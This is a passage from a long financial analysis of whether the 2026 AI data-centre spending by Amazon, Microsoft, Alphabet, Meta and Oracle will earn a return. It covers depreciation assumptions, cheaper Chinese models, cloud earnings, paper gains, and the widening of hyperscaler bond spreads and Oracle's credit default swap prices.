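Some of the mortgage comparison applies here. A lab that spends more than it earns depends on new investors just as those homeowners depended on new lenders, and investors could lose confidence in both labs at once. The cloud companies' business is also concentrated in far fewer customers than a bank's mortgage lending. And stronger companies are using their credit to back weaker ones, as the insurer AIG did when it guaranteed risky mortgage debt. Semafor makes this comparison about Nvidia, Broadcom and Google, and adds that General Electric and General Motors nearly collapsed in 2008 because of their finance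 arms.

The hyperscalers have much more room to absorb losses than large investment banks had before the 2008 financial crisis. Those banks held about $30 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money, so a small fall in the value of the assets could wipe them out. Alphabet's debt of about $100 billion in mid-2026 was equal to little more than six months of its operating cash flow, most of which doesn't depend on renting servers to AI labs. In Investment Officer, a publication for professional investors, Robert M. Almeida similarly argues that a poor return on investment is the main danger for the big hyperscalers, and that insolvency is a lesser concern. Neoclouds are less protected because they have little income apart from renting out servers.

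A cloud company can also rent a failed lab's chips to another customer. It could do so quickly while customers are queuing for capacity. After a failure, demand would depend on why the lab failed. If businesses had decided that AI wasn't worth paying for, few other customers would want the chips. But Wood expects customers to move to cheap Chinese models, which also need servers. In that scenario, some of the business that OpenAI and Anthropic lost would return to the cloud companies through other customers, probably at lower prices.

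Chips are worse collateral than houses because they don't last as long. According to an article from PREA, an association of institutional property investors, Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise argued in the November 2025 paper *Bubble or Nothing* that the industry was fragile because its cash flows did not cover its liabilities and its collateral was losing value.

### If the labs never pay 30%

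A rough calculation shows the scale of the possible loss. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic owe half of the $2.34 trillion, or $1.17 trillion, and never pay 30% of it. The cloud companies lose $351 billion of revenue. (The 30% is an assumption for the sake of the example, not a forecast.)

Anthropic's contracts with Google and Microsoft run for about seven years, so the loss averages about $50 billion a year. That is nearly 7% of the $760 billion of operating cash flow implied by Wood's May projection for 2026, although his group of companies probably included Meta instead of Oracle. If the cloud companies found new tenants at half the price, the loss would fall to $25 billion a year.

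Customers in trouble don't usually underpay by the same amount every year. The labs might instead pay in full for almost five years and then stop. The total loss would still be $351 billion, but the cloud companies would lose $167 billion a year for about two years. By then the chips they bought in 2026 would be near the end of their useful lives and would have earned back much of their cost. A failure in 2028 would do more damage, because the chips would be nearly new, most of the contract payments would be outstanding and the cloud companies would have just borrowed to build data centres.

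## Will the spending earn a return?

A cloud company can lose money on a data centre even if every customer pays in full. Those payments have to cover electricity, staff and replacement equipment, and still leave a return for investors. Wood doubts that they will be enough to do this.

### What one year's spending has to earn

In July, Wood put the 2026 spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta at $695 billion. *Alphabet postQ* (Kataria, 2026) reports that Alphabet spends about 60% of its total on servers and 40% on data centres and networking equipment. If the other three companies split their spending the same way, servers account for $417 billion of the combined total, and data centres and networking equipment for $278 billion.

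If the servers last six years and the rest lasts twenty, depreciation is about $83 billion a year. Investors who want a 10% return on the original cost need about another $70 billion, so the assets have to bring in about $153 billion in their first full year, after running costs but before tax.

| Needed in the first full year | Servers last six years | Servers last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of servers | $69.5 billion | $139.0 billion |
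| Depreciation of buildings and networks | $13.9 billion | $13.9 billion |
| 10% return on $695 billion | $69.5 billion | $69.5 billion |
| **Total** | **$152.9 billion** | **$222.4 billion** |

If the servers last only three years, depreciation alone is $153 billion. A company that assumed they would last six years and earned exactly the first total would report a 10% return while only recovering its costs.

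Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) notes that some of the $695 billion is unrelated to AI. Amazon's plan, for instance, includes robots and satellites, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). On the other hand, twenty years is a long life for networking equipment. 格隆汇's (Gelonghui's) *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) ("Azure surges 48% as Microsoft posts 'explosive' results") reports that Microsoft put about 75% of its capex in the latest quarter into short-lived assets. If all four companies did the same, the first total would rise to about $165 billion.

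The equipment has to earn less each year as it ages, because investors have less money tied up in it. But each new year of spending adds to the total that must be earned. In October, Wood quoted analysts' consensus forecast of $993 billion in spending for 2027 and questioned whether the companies would spend that much. On the same assumptions, that spending would have to earn about another $218 billion in its first full year.

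### Goldman's estimate

Goldman Sachs published a fuller calculation in September, covering the same four companies plus Oracle and SpaceX. It expects them to spend $1.73 trillion on AI computing in 2026 and 2027. To earn what Goldman calls a 15% return, they would need $1.42 trillion of revenue from those assets between 2028 and 2030, according to 赵 (Zhao Ying), in *高盛测算：“AI第二阶段”的“资本缺口”要怎么补？* ("How to fill the 'capital gap' in AI's second phase"). Of the roughly $475 billion needed each year, about $276 billion would cover depreciation, $164 billion would be operating profit, and most of the rest would cover running costs.

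The 15% return is less demanding than it sounds. Zhang Yaqi's *AI资本开支冲向1.7万亿美元，回报要达到什么水平才算合理？* ("What return would justify $1.7 trillion of AI capex?") explains that Goldman measures it against an average year's spending, but the companies will have spent two years' worth. On the full $1.73 trillion, the return is about 7.5% after tax, or 9.5% before tax.

Goldman's estimate therefore requires about $25 a year after running costs for every $100 spent, close to the $22 in the simple calculation. The difference is mainly because Goldman assumes that computing equipment lasts five years and buildings fifteen. A 15% return on the full amount would take about $1.9 trillion of revenue over the three years, the top of Goldman's published range. Just covering costs would take about $0.9 trillion.

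Goldman thinks the companies can earn a return on the spending. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud had a combined backlog of $1.69 trillion in June, and their owners need about $1 trillion of the $1.42 trillion. This comparison is too favourable, because customers will pay some of the backlog after 2030, and data centres built before 2026 or after 2027 will earn part of it. Goldman also leaves out leased data centres and special-purpose vehicles (SPVs), whose rent the companies have to pay with money from the same customers.

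Current rents are better evidence. Li Jia reports in *科技巨头砸这么多钱，AI投资回报率到底行不行?* ("Is the return on AI investment good enough?") that Morgan Stanley estimates a cloud company renting out AI processors takes in about $23 billion a year per gigawatt of data-centre power capacity and earns a 31% return. Goldman's hurdle is $11.6 billion per gigawatt, so rents could fall by about half before the companies missed it, if the data centres stayed as full as Goldman assumes.

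Shareholders may want much more than that. In January, Goldman strategist Snider estimated that big technology companies would need over $1 trillion in annual profit to maintain the returns their investors were used to, more than double the $450 billion analysts expected for 2026, according to Fortune (2026). A company could clear the September hurdle and pay its lenders comfortably but still be a bad investment for people who bought its shares at a high price.

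### Chinese models and cheaper tokens

Wood expects competition to push revenue below any such hurdle. His main evidence comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers use many companies' models through one account. Open Magazine reported that in the week to 19 July, the leading Chinese models there processed 36.4 trillion tokens and the top US models 7.4 trillion. In the week to 27 September, the figures were 76.1 trillion and 14.2 trillion. Wood also cited an estimate that Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, performs 95% as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

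Use of the Chinese models grew fastest before mid-July, rising about eightfold from 4.4 trillion tokens a week in late April. Over the next ten weeks it roughly doubled, but use of the top US models nearly doubled too, so the Chinese share of the combined total rose only from 83% to 84%.

OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. Its counts leave out people who use ChatGPT or Google's Gemini app, as well as businesses that buy directly from a model developer or through their usual cloud provider. Its customers can change models easily, so they probably care more about price than a bank that has spent months testing one model. It also counts all tokens equally, regardless of price.

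At the market's average price of $0.98 per million, all 90 trillion of those September tokens would have cost about $89 million. Anthropic alone took in about $1.3 billion a week that quarter. Even if OpenRouter's users paid several times the average price, they would account for a small fraction of the industry's revenue. The data are useful as an early sign of what price-conscious developers choose, but they can't show that American companies are losing most of their paying customers.

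The $0.98 comes from an index by the data company Silicon Data. The index had fallen 52% since May, to a record low, according to Long. An average price can fall because sellers cut their prices or because buyers move to cheaper models. Sellers were cutting prices by June, when OpenAI and Anthropic were in a price war, according to 龙 (Long Yue) in *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* ("Goldman expects tech giants' capex to reach $1.4 trillion in 2027").

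Whether lower token prices reduce profit depends on how many more tokens the company sells and what each one costs to produce. Suppose a company sells a trillion tokens at $2 per million, and producing them costs $1 per million. It earns a $1 million profit on $2 million in revenue. A year later the price has halved to $1 per million, but customers buy three trillion tokens, so revenue rises to $3 million. If better chips and software have cut the production cost to $0.40 per million, profit rises to $1.8 million. If the cost has fallen only to $0.80, profit falls to $0.6 million.

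Amazon's figures for Bedrock, its service for using AI models from several developers, suggest that revenue can grow even as prices fall. The number of tokens Bedrock processed rose nearly 17-fold in a year, while spending by Fortune 500 companies rose nearly sevenfold, according to Wallstreetcn's account of the October earnings call. If those companies are typical of Bedrock's customers, the average price per token fell by about 60%. Amazon did not disclose what the tokens cost to produce.

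Prices haven't fallen equally for every kind of model. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October that high-quality models were fetching more per token than the company had expected. In its September report, Goldman expects heavy price pressure on basic models and much less on the most capable ones, according to 智通财经's (Zhitong Finance's) *高盛测算AI算力豪赌* (2026) ("Goldman tallies the AI computing gamble"). Goldman also thinks lower prices will lead people to use AI for more things.

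Falling prices could also persuade customers to wait. In June, Rich Privorotsky, who runs a trading desk at Goldman, warned that a business expecting AI to be much cheaper in a year has good reason to postpone its spending. 李 (Li Jia) reports the argument in *高盛交易台深度拆解：AI资本盛宴背后，货币化难题正悄然浮出水面* ("Behind the AI spending feast, a monetisation problem surfaces"). It applies most to projects whose benefits are uncertain, as many projects' benefits were in the spring. Goldman found that 11% of companies reporting first-quarter results had measured a productivity gain from a particular use of AI, but only 2% had measured an effect on their earnings. Uber used up its annual AI budget in a single quarter.

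Later evidence is more encouraging. Morgan Stanley found that about 25% of S&P 500 companies could quantify some benefit from AI by the second quarter, up from 14% a year earlier. Morgan Stanley's test seems looser than Goldman's, so the two results don't show a rise from 2% to 25%. Cloud companies still had more orders than they could fill in October, which suggests that customers weren't holding back on a large scale.

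Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that within two or three years, six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of the work customers want done (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is close to Wood's view that models are becoming interchangeable. But Jassy expects Amazon to benefit, because it can host whichever models its customers prefer.

Jassy's argument holds for a company that rents out computing power, as long as its customers run the winning models in its data centres rather than in China. It is weaker for a company that has spent heavily on developing its own model, as Google and Meta have. The cloud companies would also still depend on OpenAI and Anthropic, which would suffer most from cheap competition.

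### What the cloud businesses earn now

If cheap models were already ruining the return on data centres, the damage should have started to appear in the results of the companies that rent them out. In the third quarter, all three big cloud businesses grew faster than in the second:

| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Growth in the second quarter | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
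| Amazon Web Services | $46.0 billion | 39% | 37% | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% | 43% | not reported |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | 82% | 36% |

The operating margin is operating profit as a share of revenue, so it already accounts for depreciation. Based on the profits in Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026), AWS's margin rose from about 35% to 39% in a year. Google Cloud's margin was 35.6% in the second quarter, on revenue of $24.8 billion. Alphabet then warned that renting extra capacity from other companies would reduce the margin, but it still rose slightly to 36.2%, according to the figures in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Microsoft gave Azure's quarterly revenue in dollars for the first time, according to Bishop's *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (2026), but it doesn't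 say how profitable Azure is.

Together, the three businesses took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or $157 billion at a yearly rate. That is slightly above the $153 billion in the simple calculation, but the comparison is generous, because the $157 billion is revenue before running costs. (Meta's share of the spending, for its part, has to pay off mainly through advertising, which these figures leave out.)

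A more direct test is to compare the growth in AWS's profit with Amazon's capital spending. AWS's operating profit rose by $6.3 billion from the same quarter a year earlier, or about $25 billion annualized. Amazon's net spending on property and equipment was about $116 billion in the year to September 2025 and $211 billion in the following year, judging by the cash flow figures in Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026). The annualized profit increase is 22% of the first year's spending and 12% of the second year's.

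Both percentages are rough, because some of the spending went on warehouses and some of the extra profit came from ordinary computing on older machines. The first percentage is probably more informative, because much of the latest equipment has had little time to earn anything. Even the second percentage is above the 10% in the simple calculation, so Amazon's recent spending appears to be paying off so far.

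Demand still exceeds supply. Jassy said Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that "customers are gobbling it up". He forecast that AWS would grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Hood said Microsoft's customers also wanted more capacity than the company had. Executives spending this much have an interest in describing demand as strong, but rental prices for AI processors support their claims. Goldman found those prices close to the top of their range since 2022, according to Open Magazine's *The $1 Trillion AI Bet*.

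High rents during a shortage don't guarantee high rents in 2029, when the companies will have installed far more capacity. Some of Google Cloud's growth also comes from selling hardware, which customers pay for once instead of every month. Fierce Network's *Google Cloud surges, but Alphabet’s AI capex problem grows* reports that Google Cloud began recording revenue from sales of complete TPU systems in the second quarter.

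After the second quarter, the research firm Morningstar concluded in *Alphabet Earnings* that returns were "showing up for Alphabet across its primary segments", citing the cloud results and 17% growth in search revenue. In the third quarter, cloud growth accelerated but search growth slowed to 12%. That makes the case for Alphabet's cloud spending stronger than it was in July, but weakens the case that AI is lifting its advertising business.

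In *Why the Macro Data Says AI Is Not a Bubble* (2026), Citi bases its case on data for the whole US economy. The bank points out that profits shrank as a share of output during the dot-com and housing bubbles but are now close to a record. Corporate interest payments are about 1.3% of output, compared with an average of 3.1% in those bubbles. American production of high-tech goods was growing by 11% a year in June, far below the roughly 50% of the dot-com years.

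These figures are good evidence that American companies as a whole are not overstretched. They are little help in judging the return on data centres, because the averages mostly reflect thousands of companies that don't build any. The production figure probably understates the boom, since it covers only goods made in the United States and many AI chips come from Taiwan and South Korea.

### Paper gains in the profits

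Wood distrusts the profits that make the hyperscalers look healthy. Over the year to June 2026, the four companies' combined profits rose by $222 billion, to $581 billion, while their "other" non-operating income, mainly paper gains on stakes in private companies, rose by $224 billion. He concludes that paper gains account for the entire increase in profits.

He attributes these gains to the circular financing between hyperscalers and AI developers. Alphabet's record second-quarter profit, most of which was unrealized, is an example.

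Wood's comparison probably overstates the effect of paper gains slightly, because the $224 billion in gains appears to be before tax and the $222 billion increase in profits after it. Alphabet's tax on its second-quarter gain was about 22%. At that rate, the four companies' paper gains would account for about $175 billion of the increase, or roughly four fifths, and everything else for $47 billion.

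Gains on shareholdings make net income a poor measure of whether data centres earn a return, but they are not evidence that data centres fail to earn one. Operating profit excludes these gains, and Alphabet's rose 30% in the second quarter, from $31.3 billion to $40.8 billion. The AWS and Google Cloud margins exclude them too, though some of the two businesses' revenue comes from AI developers in which their parent companies own shares.

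Gains and losses on investments made net income misleading in both directions in the third quarter. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026) reports that the loss on Alphabet's shareholdings reduced its net income by $6.7 billion. Amazon's net income fell 2.4%, mainly because the same quarter of 2025 had included $9.5 billion of gains on its investment in Anthropic. Microsoft's net income rose 32%, helped by a small gain on its investment in OpenAI after a $3.1 billion loss a year earlier. Excluding the gain and the loss, Microsoft's earnings per share grew 18%.

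Wood also notes that over three years, reported earnings per share in the S&P 500 grew by 18% a year, while the profits of nonfinancial companies in the US national accounts grew by only 5%. He says the gap was last this wide at the peak of the dot-com bubble, and he sees it as a sign of financial engineering. Paper gains probably contributed, since the national accounts leave them out. But the two measures also cover different companies, and large technology firms count for much more in the S&P 500, so some of the gap would exist even without any financial engineering.

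### How long does a chip last?

Operating profit also has a weakness, because it depends on how long a company expects its chips to last. Goldman lists the economic life of AI chips first among its critical assumptions about how much capital the build-out will need. A chip's economic life ends when it no longer earns enough to justify the electricity and data-centre space it uses, which can happen years before it breaks.

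The hyperscalers generally depreciate their AI chips over five or six years. Sceptics think three is more realistic, partly because Nvidia releases a new generation every year. If a new chip does three times as much work with the same electricity, customers will pay less to rent the old one. Where electricity is scarce, the owner may do better to replace a working chip with a new one. Wood accuses the companies of setting depreciation unrealistically low.

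The companies can respond that processors once used to train the most advanced models can later handle routine questions, as long as the rent covers their running costs. High processor rents are consistent with this argument, but they also reflect the current shortage. A fair test would require several generations of chips to age while supply was plentiful, which hasn't happened since the boom began.

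According to Zhang, Amazon told investors that it takes about three years to recover the cost of its servers and networking equipment, which have a useful life of five to six years. The profit therefore comes in the last two or three years. If the equipment lasts only three years, as the sceptics believe, Amazon would do no more than recover its cost.

Goldman's calculation also depends on how long the chips last. If they last three years instead of five, yearly depreciation on the $1.73 trillion would rise from $276 billion to about $438 billion. The six companies would then need roughly $635 billion of revenue a year, a third more than the original estimate.

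If the assumed chip lifetimes are wrong, the accounts will show it only after a delay. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) finds that capex is now higher relative to depreciation than at the peak of the dot-com boom, so much of the cost of the new data centres has yet to be deducted from reported profits. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% in the year to the third quarter, much less than its cloud revenue did. If depreciation growth catches up with revenue growth, margins will come under pressure even if the chips last as long as the company expects.

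Changing the chips' assumed lifetime in the accounts doesn't affect a company's cash, but having to replace them early does. At constant prices, replacing the $417 billion of servers in the simple calculation would cost about $70 billion a year if they lasted six years and $139 billion if they lasted three. A company that had borrowed to buy the first set might have to pay for the second while it still owed money on the first.

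## How did investors respond after the warning?

Bond investors had begun asking for better terms before Wood's July note. Early that month, Amazon held an unexpected $25 billion bond sale. Investors ordered 2.5 times the amount on offer, compared with 3.2 times in March, and Amazon had to add 18 to 21 basis points of yield on its longest bonds, according to Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt*. This extra yield, called a concession, compensates investors for buying new bonds instead of the company's existing ones. At 20 basis points, it costs the borrower $2 million a year for every $1 billion of bonds it sells.

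Demand weakened for hyperscaler bonds in general, including Amazon's. Torsten Slok (2026), chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, calculated that their average cover ratio fell from nearly 5 in February to below 2 in July. The ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about half a point, so investors had become choosier about hyperscalers in particular.

The February figure was unusually high, which makes the fall look steeper. Bloomberg's *Oracle $25 Billion Bond Sale Helps Ease Fears of AI Debt Wave* (2026) reported that Oracle drew record demand for its bond sale that month, after promising to raise about the same amount from shareholders. Amazon also had no difficulty raising its money in July, when orders were 2.5 times the amount on offer.

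### Late July: a bad week for shares

Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% after its results on 22 July. Investors cared less about the record profit than about the extra $15 billion of capital spending, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. Meta's shares fell 10% a week later, after it reported higher AI costs. Wood's warning probably contributed little to either fall. Alphabet's shares dropped before the press had reported his note, and both falls came right after the companies' own announcements.

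Bonds moved much less than shares. MSCI's *What Has the AI Sell-Off Looked like for Credit?* (30 July 2026) compares the share prices and credit spreads of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle during the sell-off. MSCI, which sells indices and risk models to investors, found that spreads had reacted only modestly and considered the risk of default at these companies extremely remote. Oracle was the exception, because its spreads were already higher than the others'.

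John Lloyd of the fund manager Janus Henderson had predicted roughly this in January. City AM's *Big Tech’s AI borrowing boom tests US bond market* quotes him as saying of the hyperscalers, "If AI blows up, it will be bad for their equity," but he expected their credit to remain solid.

More surprisingly, MSCI also found that from 21 July the correlation between share prices and spreads turned sharply negative for every company except Apple, meaning that spreads tended to widen on days when shares fell. That is normal for a company with a junk rating, because bad news for its shareholders also makes default more likely. At a very safe company, a fall in profit hurts shareholders without putting interest payments in doubt, so its spreads usually don't follow its share price. MSCI suggested that investors were now treating the shares and bonds of AI companies as a single bet. But its evidence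 covered little more than a week of trading, and a correlation over so short a period can easily arise by chance.

Oracle's credit default swaps (CDS) moved more than the other companies' bonds. The price of five-year protection reached a record 212 basis points in late July. Axios linked the rise to cheap Chinese models, which might reduce what Oracle can charge for computing power. CDS prices had also crept up for stronger companies. Apple, which has spent far less on AI, had the lowest price in the group.

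### A quiet September and a nervous October

Alphabet returned to the bond market in August, selling $25 billion of US dollar bonds and A$5.5 billion of Australian dollar bonds, according to AsiaOne's *Alphabet's debut Hong Kong, Singapore bond sales draw about $6.4b* (2026). Those two sales account for nearly all of the $28.7 billion of notes Alphabet reported for the third quarter, so it must have sold very little in September.

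The other hyperscalers also seem to have paused. If Wood's July and October totals count bonds in the same way, sales slowed from about $7 billion a week to less than $3 billion. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, gives a breakdown by company that adds up to $229 billion, the same as Wood's October total:

| Borrower | Bonds in US dollars, 2026 | Bonds in other currencies, 2026 |
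|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $63 billion | about $36 billion |
| Alphabet | $45 billion | about $35 billion |
| Meta | $25 billion | none listed |
| Oracle | $25 billion | none listed |
| Microsoft | none | none |

Brill, who runs North American investment-grade credit at the fund manager Invesco, published these figures on 30 November, but they appear to leave out that month's sales. They confirm that Microsoft had sold no bonds in 2026.

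The pause kept spreads down only briefly. They had peaked around the summer results and then narrowed, but in mid-October the average hyperscaler spread widened by 12 basis points in a week to 148, according to JPMorgan data in Wallstreetcn's *AI信贷悖论* (2026) ("The AI credit paradox"). That was the highest since July and 6 basis points below the peak for the year. JPMorgan thought good results might narrow spreads again, as they had in the summer. The bank found the greatest strain among smaller companies that supply equipment, computing power and electricity for AI.

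Investors' response was clearest in CoreWeave's debt. By 20 October, the price of one of its five-year bonds had fallen 16% since July and its yield had risen from 10% to 15%. The price of the company's credit default swaps implied a more than 60% chance that it would default within five years, according to an *Economist* article quoted in Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026).

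Wall Street disagreed about how much the warning mattered. Mills (2026) wrote in *Banks are pulling back* that financiers were reaching their limit on debt-funded AI spending. A person quoted in Ma's (2026) *How many canaries have we killed in the coal mine?* was unsure whether the breaking point had arrived or was "another 25 or 50 basis points higher".

### November: record orders for Meta

The hyperscalers resumed borrowing after their third-quarter results. Alphabet sold €6 billion of bonds on 2 November. On 3 November Meta announced a five-part, $15 billion bond sale, according to Business Standard's *Meta kicks off first euro bond sale* (2026), and on 4 November it sold its first euro bonds. Alphabet then went to Hong Kong and Singapore for the first time.

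| Sale | Amount | Orders | Cover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, US dollars, July | $25 billion | about $62 billion | 2.5 |
| Alphabet, euros, 2 November | €6 billion | over €17 billion | 2.8 |
| Meta, euros, 4 November | €9 billion | €53 billion | 5.9 |
| Alphabet, Hong Kong dollars, 12 November | at least HK$8 billion | over HK$24 billion | up to 3.0 |
| Alphabet, Singapore dollars, 12 November | at least S$1.5 billion | over S$2.5 billion | up to 1.7 |

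Investors' orders for Meta's bonds were the largest ever for a company's bond sale in euros, exceeding the previous record of €31 billion for the brewer AB InBev in 2016. But Meta attracted them by paying well. Its spreads over a benchmark euro interest rate ranged from 103 basis points on bonds due in 2031 to 333 on bonds due in 2065. These were 1.39 to 1.50 times as wide as the spreads on Alphabet's closest bonds, according to *Meta Paid 1.4 Times What Alphabet Did to Borrow in Euros* (Ehsan, 2026).

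The gap was widest for long-term bonds. Meta paid 263 basis points on bonds due in 2044, and Alphabet paid 185 on bonds due in 2045. On €1 billion of debt, that difference costs Meta €7.8 million a year. Ehsan points to Alphabet's higher credit ratings and to Meta's free cash flow, which had turned negative. The rating agency S&P had also put Meta on a negative outlook on 30 October, meaning it might lower the company's rating.

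A high cover ratio can therefore reflect a generous price as well as confidence. Meta first offered about 140 basis points on its shortest bonds and 370 on its longest, then cut both by 37 points once the orders came in. Its final concession cannot be measured exactly because Meta had no older euro bonds to compare with the new ones.

Alphabet's Asian ratios need a different correction because the banks arranging the sales placed HK$12.78 billion of the Hong Kong orders and S$790 million of the Singapore orders themselves. Without those orders, and at the minimum sizes Alphabet was considering, the ratios would be about 1.4 in Hong Kong and 1.1 in Singapore. Demand was still strong enough for Alphabet to lower the yields on the Hong Kong bonds by 25 to 30 basis points from its first offer. The ten-year bonds priced at 5.20%, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Prices First Hong Kong and Singapore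 Dollar Bond Sales* (2026).

In early August, Continuum Economics' *AI Optimism and Credit Markets?* argued that it would be a bad sign if investors would buy only the short and medium-term bonds of some AI borrowers. In November, investors did buy Meta bonds due in 2065, though they demanded a high return.

### The sell-off of 5 November

The day after Meta's euro sale, technology shares had one of their worst days of the year. The companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost $2.5 trillion of market value, and the index entered a correction, a fall of at least 10% from its recent high. According to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026), some banks that had competed to finance AI projects a few weeks earlier now said they would be reluctant to do more, even with a guarantee from a leading technology company. The midterm elections two days before had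 added to their doubts, because they expected tighter oversight of data centres.

Alphabet issued its Asian bonds a week after the sell-off, so the strongest borrowers could evidently still sell debt. Weaker borrowers had more trouble. The neocloud Nebius considered a high-yield bond in September and shelved it in October, though it later arranged a $3.5 billion loan secured on its assets. CoreWeave's shares were down about 35% for the year. These details are from the same Reuters reporting, as relayed by The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026).

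Brill writes that, besides a higher yield, lenders also wanted faster repayment of principal, stronger leases and more collateral, and preferred finished data centres to those under construction. He expected AI bonds to get cheaper and was holding back cash to buy them later. He therefore had a reason to welcome wider spreads, but his plan also shows that a borrower can face a worse market even when investors are still willing to buy its debt.

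By early December, AI bonds had been falling alongside shares for about two months, and data-centre debt had fallen most, according to The News International's *Huge divide comes undone as AI debt selloff starts* (2026). The wider bond market was calm. Brill put the average investment-grade spread in the high 70s, about half the hyperscaler average in mid-October. Maturity may explain some of that difference, because hyperscalers sell many long bonds, which usually have wider spreads.

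### Oracle's record

Oracle is the hyperscaler whose debt worried investors most. The price of insuring it nearly tripled in a year:

| Date | Five-year CDS price | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2025 | 139 basis points | $139,000 | 11% |
| Late July 2026 | 212 basis points | $212,000 | 16% |
| 25 November 2026 | 356 basis points | $356,000 | 26% |
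| 4 December 2026 | 385 basis points | $385,000 | 27% |

The first price is from Cooper of Reuters, and the third is from 东方财富网's *甲骨文5年期信用违约互换（CDS）上涨17个基点至356个基点的历史高位* (2026) ("Oracle's five-year CDS rises 17 basis points to a record 356"). On 4 December, the CDS price rose another 21 basis points and Oracle's shares fell 7.8% after reports that OpenAI had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%. Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47%, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

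The last column is a rough calculation that assumes bondholders recover 40% after a default, a common convention. A seller of protection who charges 3.85% a year and loses 60% in a default breaks even if about 6.4% of such borrowers default each year, or 27% over five years. Traders probably think the true odds are lower, because sellers want to make a profit.

The price of CDS also depends on how much protection lenders want. Banks that had lent money to build Oracle's data centres were buying CDS on Oracle to limit their losses, as Treasury & Risk (2025) reported. In the ten weeks to 5 December 2025, traders bought and sold about $9.2 billion of Oracle CDS, up from $410 million in the same period a year earlier. A bank that doubles its loans to Oracle may want twice as much protection even if it doesn't think Oracle is more likely to fail. Such hedging can raise the price over months, but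 it is a poor explanation for a jump on the day of bad news about OpenAI.

### Small sums, large consequences

For the biggest companies, the extra interest is tiny. In October Wood estimated that spreads had widened by roughly 15 basis points for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. On all $194 billion of bonds in his July note, that would add about $290 million a year in interest, or four cents for every $100 of the capex he expected in 2026. This figure is too high because the companies had sold many of those bonds before spreads widened.

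Wood's figure is also out of date. By November, the spread on ten-year hyperscaler bonds had widened by about 50 basis points since the start of the year, according to Bank of America's estimate in the Reuters report. The spread for strong industrial companies outside AI had widened by about 20. Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to sell $420 billion of debt in 2027. An extra 50 basis points on that would cost $2.1 billion a year, or about 21 cents for every $100 of the $993 billion in capex that analysts forecast, which is too little to make Amazon or Alphabet cancel a data centre.

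Investors who already own the bonds lose more. If a ten-year bond pays 5% and investors start to demand 5.5%, its price falls by just under 4%, a loss equal to most of a year's interest. Investors who have just taken that loss are likely to ask for a larger concession at the next sale.

Higher yields could eventually slow construction. Slok described the mechanism in late July: as borrowing costs rise, the least profitable planned data centres stop earning enough to cover them, and companies stop building those first (Slok (2026), in *The Market Is Asking Questions*). Goldman's September estimate of what the spending needs to earn works out at about 9.5% a year before tax. A company that earns exactly that makes a good profit if it borrows at 5.4%, as Meta did in euros for bonds due in 2038. It has about one percentage point left at Oracle's 8.47%, and at CoreWeave's 15% it loses money on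 every dollar it borrows. (At today's rents for AI processors, a data centre earns far more than 9.5%, so even CoreWeave may come out ahead for now.)

This would affect the hyperscalers even if their own borrowing stayed cheap, because they rely on developers and neoclouds for some of their capacity. A developer that can't get a loan can't finish the building that a cloud company has agreed to rent.

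Spreads are also a useful signal because bond prices change every day and reflect the views of investors with money at stake, whereas companies publish accounts once a quarter. But the signal can be wrong. Spreads also rose around the summer results, and investors who sold then missed the recovery.

### Default, supply or Treasury yields?

Investors and analysts have offered three explanations for the higher borrowing costs. The simplest is that yields on US government bonds (Treasuries) have risen. Axios pointed out in July that this would have made borrowing more expensive even if nobody doubted the companies. Treasury yields explain part of the total yield, but a rise in them doesn't automatically widen credit spreads, which measure only the extra yield above a government bond. In the October week when hyperscaler spreads widened by 12 basis points, yields on investment-grade bonds as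 a whole fell by 22 basis points.

The second explanation is that the companies sold too many bonds at once. JPMorgan's strategists wrote in mid-July that investors were trying "to rationally price in an accelerating pace of issuance", which ANI reported again in August. According to ANI's *Hyperscalers Have $1.7T Debt Capacity for AI* (2026), the strategists rejected the idea that insurers, which are major buyers, had reached their limits on these companies' debt. JPMorgan estimated that the hyperscalers could borrow far more before investors worried about owning too much of their debt.

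Supply did grow very quickly. Slok (2026) found in *How Diversified Is Your Portfolio, Really?* that hyperscalers' share of the main US investment-grade index rose from 2.7% in July 2025 to 4.8% in August 2026. Slok (2026) also reported in *The AI Buildout Is Expanding the Role of Private IG* that AI-related borrowers accounted for nearly 40% of new long-dated bonds. He concluded that public markets could not absorb all the debt to come and that private lenders would have to take more. His firm, Apollo, is a large private lender and would benefit if he is right. Still, the supply explanation fits the concession Amazon paid on its longest bonds and the wide spreads on Meta's.

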